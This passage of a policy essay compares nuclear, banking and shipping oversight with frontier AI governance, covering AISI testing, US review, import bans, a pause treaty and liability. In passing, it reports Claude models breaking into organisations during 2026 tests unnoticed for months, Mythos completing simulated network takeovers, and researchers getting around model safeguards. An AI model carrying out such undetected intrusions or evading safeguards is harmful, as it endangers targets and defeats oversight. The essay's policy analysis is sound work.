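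Under these treaties, the plant's operator has to pay even if it was not at fault, but a country can usually cap the operator's liability. The members of the mainly western European treaty agreed in 2004 that the cap must be at least €700 million, but the change took effect only in 2022. Fukushima's operator has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, many times that amount. Victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. Some countries with many reactors, including China, belong to none of the treaties.

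### Which field is closest to frontier AI?

Nuclear power is the closest comparison of the three for the worst harms from AI. In both fields, a country can refuse the product and still be harmed by it, and the decisions that matter happen in another country before anything crosses the border. A port inspector can board an arriving ship and hold it until the owner repairs it, but a country can't do that with a reactor across the border or an AI system that a foreign company is still developing.

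In some ways, AI is harder for outsiders to monitor than nuclear power. Sweden detected Chernobyl with its own instruments, but organisations that Claude models broke into during tests in 2026 noticed nothing for months. A reactor also stays in one place, and most of the damage from an accident is likely to be nearby, so the licensing state bears a larger share of the harm than it might from an AI-assisted cyberattack.

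In banking, British and Dutch officials could see Icesave's customers and deposits, but whether savers would get their money back depended on what was in Landsbanki's accounts and Iceland's reserves. A government whose people use a foreign AI model is in a similar position, since it can test the model but may know little about how the company trained it or how well it is protected from theft. The British solution, requiring a local subsidiary, would give that government more control over how the company serves people in its country, but would not protect them from someone using the model elsewhere.

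Shipping is the least like frontier AI, although some cases are similar. A government can test a finished model before allowing its sale, much as an inspector boards a ship, and a bad result could warn other countries. A model that a country has refused is more like the Prestige, whose oil reached Spain even though Spain never had the ship in port. Inspectors in other countries could have boarded the Prestige when it called at their ports, but an AI system that causes harm during development may not have reached any foreign market where a regulator could test it.

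## What else could justify relying on another state's AI verdict?

Proposals for frontier AI include counterparts to port inspections, shared bank supervision and liability for nuclear accidents. Each could replace part of the protection that was supposed to come from the approving state's own exposure to harm. Independent testing lets a relying state check the verdict, so the approving state's motives matter less. Trade bans and liability change those motives by making a lax verdict costly, and a treaty can remove at least part of the decision from the approving state's control.

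| Substitute | What it does | Harm it could reduce | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the relying state | Makes the verdict checkable | Mainly exported harm | Access to the model |
| An international body that certifies national oversight, backed by import bans | Makes lax oversight costly and moves the setting of standards elsewhere | Exported harm and some spillover harm | Large markets that are willing to ban imports |
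| A treaty that can stop development | Moves the decision elsewhere | Both kinds, including harm before release | The United States and China as members |
| Cross-border liability or pooled compensation | Makes a lax verdict costly | Harm that victims can trace and someone can pay for | Courts or a fund that can collect the money |

### Testing the model independently

Britain has gone furthest in testing other countries' models. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the leading AI companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an opinion article by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

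In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety. AISI published its findings within a week.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The harder kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

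The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI's results also became outdated quickly. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

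Britain can use tests like these to learn something about an American model without trusting either the US government or the developer. The tests can also protect people in other countries. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all. Those fixes would have benefited even a country that had banned GPT-5.

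But AISI cannot make a company fix anything or overrule another government. It wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as certification that a model is safe, because nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. A good result therefore gives only limited support for a foreign approval, though a bad one is a strong reason to distrust it.

Few other countries could do this work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared to set up institutions than to test models or verify compliance. A country without its own testers could use AISI's results, but it would then rely on Britain.

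Britain may be a better judge of American AI models than the United States in one respect, because it receives less of the profit from them. Under Beck and colleagues' model of bank supervision, it would therefore have less reason to be lenient. But Britain also has its own AI industry to promote, and AISI needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

### Who controls access to the model?

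AISI also needs the US government's goodwill. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and also "because they're American companies".

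Anthropic appears to have complied. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to some American organisations and did not give it to AISI. It said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

In October the administration reportedly decided that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. This comes from a Telegraph report, as relayed by Reuters in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented.

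Britain had no legal right to test these models before the dispute, and the reported reversal did not give it one. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" and built on the two countries' intelligence ties. If a single request from the White House can interrupt even that partnership, countries with weaker ties to Washington can expect less reliable access.

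A short delay does little damage where Britain can keep the harm out, because hospitals and government departments can wait for AISI's results before using a model. The delay matters more for spillover harm, since someone could use the model against British targets in the meantime.

Britain could make testing a condition of sale, as medicines regulators do. A developer that wanted British customers would then have a commercial reason to submit its model for testing. But the condition would not have affected Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. Foreign aviation regulators faced a similar limit in the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the 737 MAX, which took place because the FAA had invited them.

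### What outsiders can learn from the American review

When AISI cannot test a model, Britain has to rely on what American agencies disclose about their own review, and they disclose very little. Trump's June 2026 order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the government checks the result. Participating developers then share those models with the government before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The government has published no criteria for choosing the partners. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

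This work is a poor basis for reliance, even if the agencies do it well. A test of hacking ability provides no evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. The process also selects models for the government to examine early, and selection does not mean that a model has been found safe.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the government's standards. That would give foreign governments some assurance that experts outside the NSA had looked for mistakes. Those governments would still have to take the results on trust unless the United States shared them.

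American decisions can abruptly affect users in other countries. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

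The episode reportedly began when Amazon's security researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary, and the Commerce Department acted after a rushed 24 hours. Anthropic said the department's letter contained no specific details of the danger. When Rasser wrote about the episode in July, it was still unclear whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's findings.

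Foreign governments could take some comfort from how quickly the United States stopped access to two leading models, about a day after hearing of a problem. The FAA, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying for months after the first crash. But the order restricted only foreigners' access, so it is weak evidence that American officials would act to protect people abroad. Foreign users could not tell whether officials had found a serious danger or overreacted. Some suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic in March over limits on how its models could be used. The politics made the decision hard to interpret as a judgement about safety, as with Canada's delay over the Gulfstream jets.

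Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies. If the agency's procedure were known, those allies could at least study it, as medicines regulators study each other's methods before relying on each other's decisions.

### Certifying regulators and banning imports

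An international body could assess regulators instead of individual models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that met them. It would check whether a country had written the standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still oversee the companies, but a country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

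In one version, certified countries would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a large model, a company would have to tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use. The company or an outside body would also assess the risks.

Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of any product made with AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop selling it the chips needed to build AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, the punishment would be automatic unless governments acted to stop it.

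The threat of a ban could make a self-interested state more careful. In the earlier example, the approving state would gain 5 units from an AI system and lose 400 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, its expected loss is 4 units, so it comes out 1 unit ahead and approves the system. It would refuse if approval also meant losing more than 1 unit of trade. If the IAIO had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the lax decision, the state would have to stand to lose more than 2 units of trade before it refused. Its refusal would also protect countries that could not have kept the harm out themselves.

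The threat of an import ban is weakest against the states whose decisions matter most. A country that banned American AI would lose many of the best models and would have to identify which of its imports were made with help from American AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. They expect the incentive to be strong if most large markets take part, but the United States and China are two of the largest.

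Certification would also cover a country's oversight in general, and a good regulator can still make a bad decision. An international body would probably have certified the FAA in 2017, the year the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Four years before the Fukushima accident, international reviewers considered Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent. The proposal also leaves out AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence use, which could do some of the worst harm.

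Trager and colleagues find aviation and banking encouraging. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain some of that. The share of countries that complied with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The banking figures are better evidence that pressure from other countries can change a government's rules, but they don't show how much less money criminals laundered.

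### What has happened to the idea since 2023?

Countries have not created the IAIO or anything like it. Trager and colleagues hoped a summit would lead countries to agree on its structure within six months. Instead, governments set up national testing bodies, and in 2024 ten founding members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, launched a network to connect them. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since established their own institutes.

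Interest in a stronger international body revived in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that they wanted countries to share incident reports, and that the United Nations might back the new body.

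The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the companies' plan for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. A week later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It wanted the United States to lead this work.

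Common measurements would make it easier for a relying state to compare one country's test results with another's. But a body run by American companies under American leadership would not give that state an independent judgement, and neither plan includes anything like the import bans that were supposed to make governments comply. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start with whatever minimum standards they agree on and admit others later. The signatories of the September call could try this, but they would have little influence over American developers unless they were prepared to restrict access to their markets.

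### A treaty that can stop development

Import bans and local tests come too late to prevent harm that happens while a company is still developing a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty for that stage. Members would agree on a threshold for training computation, above which any model would need close oversight. National safety institutes would test such a model several times during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make the developer pause.

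Crossing the computing threshold would only trigger the tests, and whether work stopped would depend on the institutes' judgement of the risk. Accredited private auditors would also check each developer's security and safety culture, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. Governments could look for hidden projects by tracking chip sales and data centres' energy use, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

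A treaty of this kind would address the fear of a rival, which can lead a government to go ahead even when it takes the danger seriously. An American government that paused a project would know that China had promised to do the same, and inspections would give it some way to check.

Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who would have the final say. They assign the judgement to an international network of national institutes, which would also set the computing threshold, but they don't explain what would happen if the American institute considered an American model safe and the others disagreed. They also note that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would need to recognise each other's results. The American institute would then do the most important tests on American models, and other countries would again rely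 on an American verdict.

Members could give foreign institutes more power, but the voting rule would matter greatly. Suppose ten institutes judge a safe model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding it too dangerous. If any one institute could order a pause, the chance of a mistaken pause would be about 65 per cent. If a pause required six votes, the chance would be far below 1 per cent, but a danger that only a few institutes had noticed would no longer stop a project. In practice the institutes would use similar tests and so make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of having ten.

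The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also differ on where to set the threshold. They range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Any fixed number would become less strict over time, because better methods let companies train equally capable models with less computation.

It is harder to decide what evidence should stop a project. Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe, as companies in other high-risk industries do, but they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

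Scholefield and colleagues largely side with Miotti and Wasil, since the institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes insisted on proof, they might have to stop every large model. If they accepted less, the treaty's protection would depend on how cautious they were, and a government that wanted its companies to win could appoint people who were easy to convince.

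The United States seems unlikely to accept such a treaty soon. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although Reuters saw signs of a change in October, when his AI task force said developers had to report security incidents.

### Making someone pay for harm abroad

Liability directly changes the approving state's incentives by making it bear the cost of harm abroad. In the approval rule example, a state approved a product worth $10 million to it because it would bear only $8 million of the $20 million in expected harm. If it also had to compensate victims abroad, it would reject the product. The law could instead make the developer pay, since a self-interested state also counts its own companies' losses.

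At present, victims would find it hard to collect compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Responsibility is harder to establish when several companies are involved. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and it gives dangerous advice, local patients have a fairly clear claim against the firm, but the American company's responsibility is unsettled.

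Other areas of law have ways to address some of these obstacles. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. A rule can also direct every claim to one company, as nuclear treaties do with a reactor's operator, so that victims don't have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. The EU's revised product liability law recognises how hard it is for people harmed by AI to get evidence, but the EU did not adopt a separate AI liability directive that the European Commission had proposed.

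Even with good rules, someone has to trace the harm. Victims may not notice an intrusion, as in Anthropic's incidents, and an attacker who uses an open model may leave no sign of which one.

A pooled fund could pay victims without waiting for anyone to establish fault, but it may do little to make states more careful in their verdicts. If ten developers contribute equally, a developer that causes $100 million of harm pays only $10 million of it. The fund for oil spills has this weakness, since a lax flag state pays nothing into it. Contributions would have to rise with each developer's risk, or with the laxity of the state that approved its models, to restore much of the missing financial exposure to wrong verdicts.

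Insurers could price the risk of ordinary harm. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, some large insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes. Private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and their losses easy to measure. Governments often have to cover losses from nuclear accidents beyond what private insurers will pay. If the approving state did this for AI, it would bear some of the cost of a lax verdict.

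Liability is least useful for the largest harms, because nobody can pay more than they have, and a state destroyed by a catastrophe would pay nothing. In the example where a catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, the approving state bears 400 units and accepts a risk of up to 1.25 per cent. If it had to compensate all the foreign victims, it would accept only 0.05 per cent. That is stricter than the world's limit of 0.08 per cent, because the state would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. But if it could afford to pay only 1,000 units, it would expect to lose 1,400 units in a catastrophe and would accept a risk of up to about 0.36 per cent, more than four times the world's limit.

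Even a solvent state may refuse to pay, as Iceland did when its voters rejected the Icesave agreements. A liability treaty would be more credible if developers had to deposit money or buy insurance in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* does not recommend a particular scheme, on the grounds that countries racing to build AI are unlikely to agree on binding rules.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and speed

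All four substitutes would give foreigners some influence over the approving state's companies, and governments may object that this violates their sovereignty. The American official who told Politico that the models belonged to "American companies" made a version of this objection. Trager and colleagues try to meet it by leaving the approving state in charge of its own companies and letting each country choose how to implement the standards. Countries could decline certification and accept the loss of trade.

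Sovereignty is also an argument for a treaty, because a foreign government already makes decisions about the safety of any country exposed to spillover harm. A treaty would limit what the approving state could do but give it some influence over its rivals' projects. That exchange is attractive only if the state believes its rivals will comply.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Inspectors who learn how a company trains its models could pass the methods to competitors or hostile governments, or hackers could steal their notes. Trager and colleagues propose limiting this risk by having each country's own regulator deal with its companies and pass on only what the international body needs. This would make the regulator's verdict harder to check, because the international body would learn about the companies mainly from the regulator it was assessing.

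Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model without full access to it. AISI published detailed results on Mythos without revealing how Anthropic had built it. A regulator can estimate how efficient new training methods have become without examining them, by comparing the computation used to train a model with its test results. For sensitive evidence, Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which persuaded governments to share intelligence on secret nuclear programmes by restricting it to a few staff who had signed confidentiality agreements. They still expect leading countries to withhold some information that it would be in the public interest to share.

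The third objection is that AI changes faster than governments can negotiate. AISI's results on Mythos were out of date within a month, whereas a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. Some researchers therefore prefer voluntary standards and agreements among smaller groups of countries. These are quicker to arrange, but a self-interested state can ignore them.

A treaty could instead fix the procedure and let experts change the details. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that regulators revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. In an emergency, the approving state can act without waiting for an international vote, as the United States did in June. The difficulty arises when the approving state does not want to act. Other countries could then ban the model within hours, but that would not prevent spillover harm, and only the approving state could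 quickly order the developer to switch the model off.
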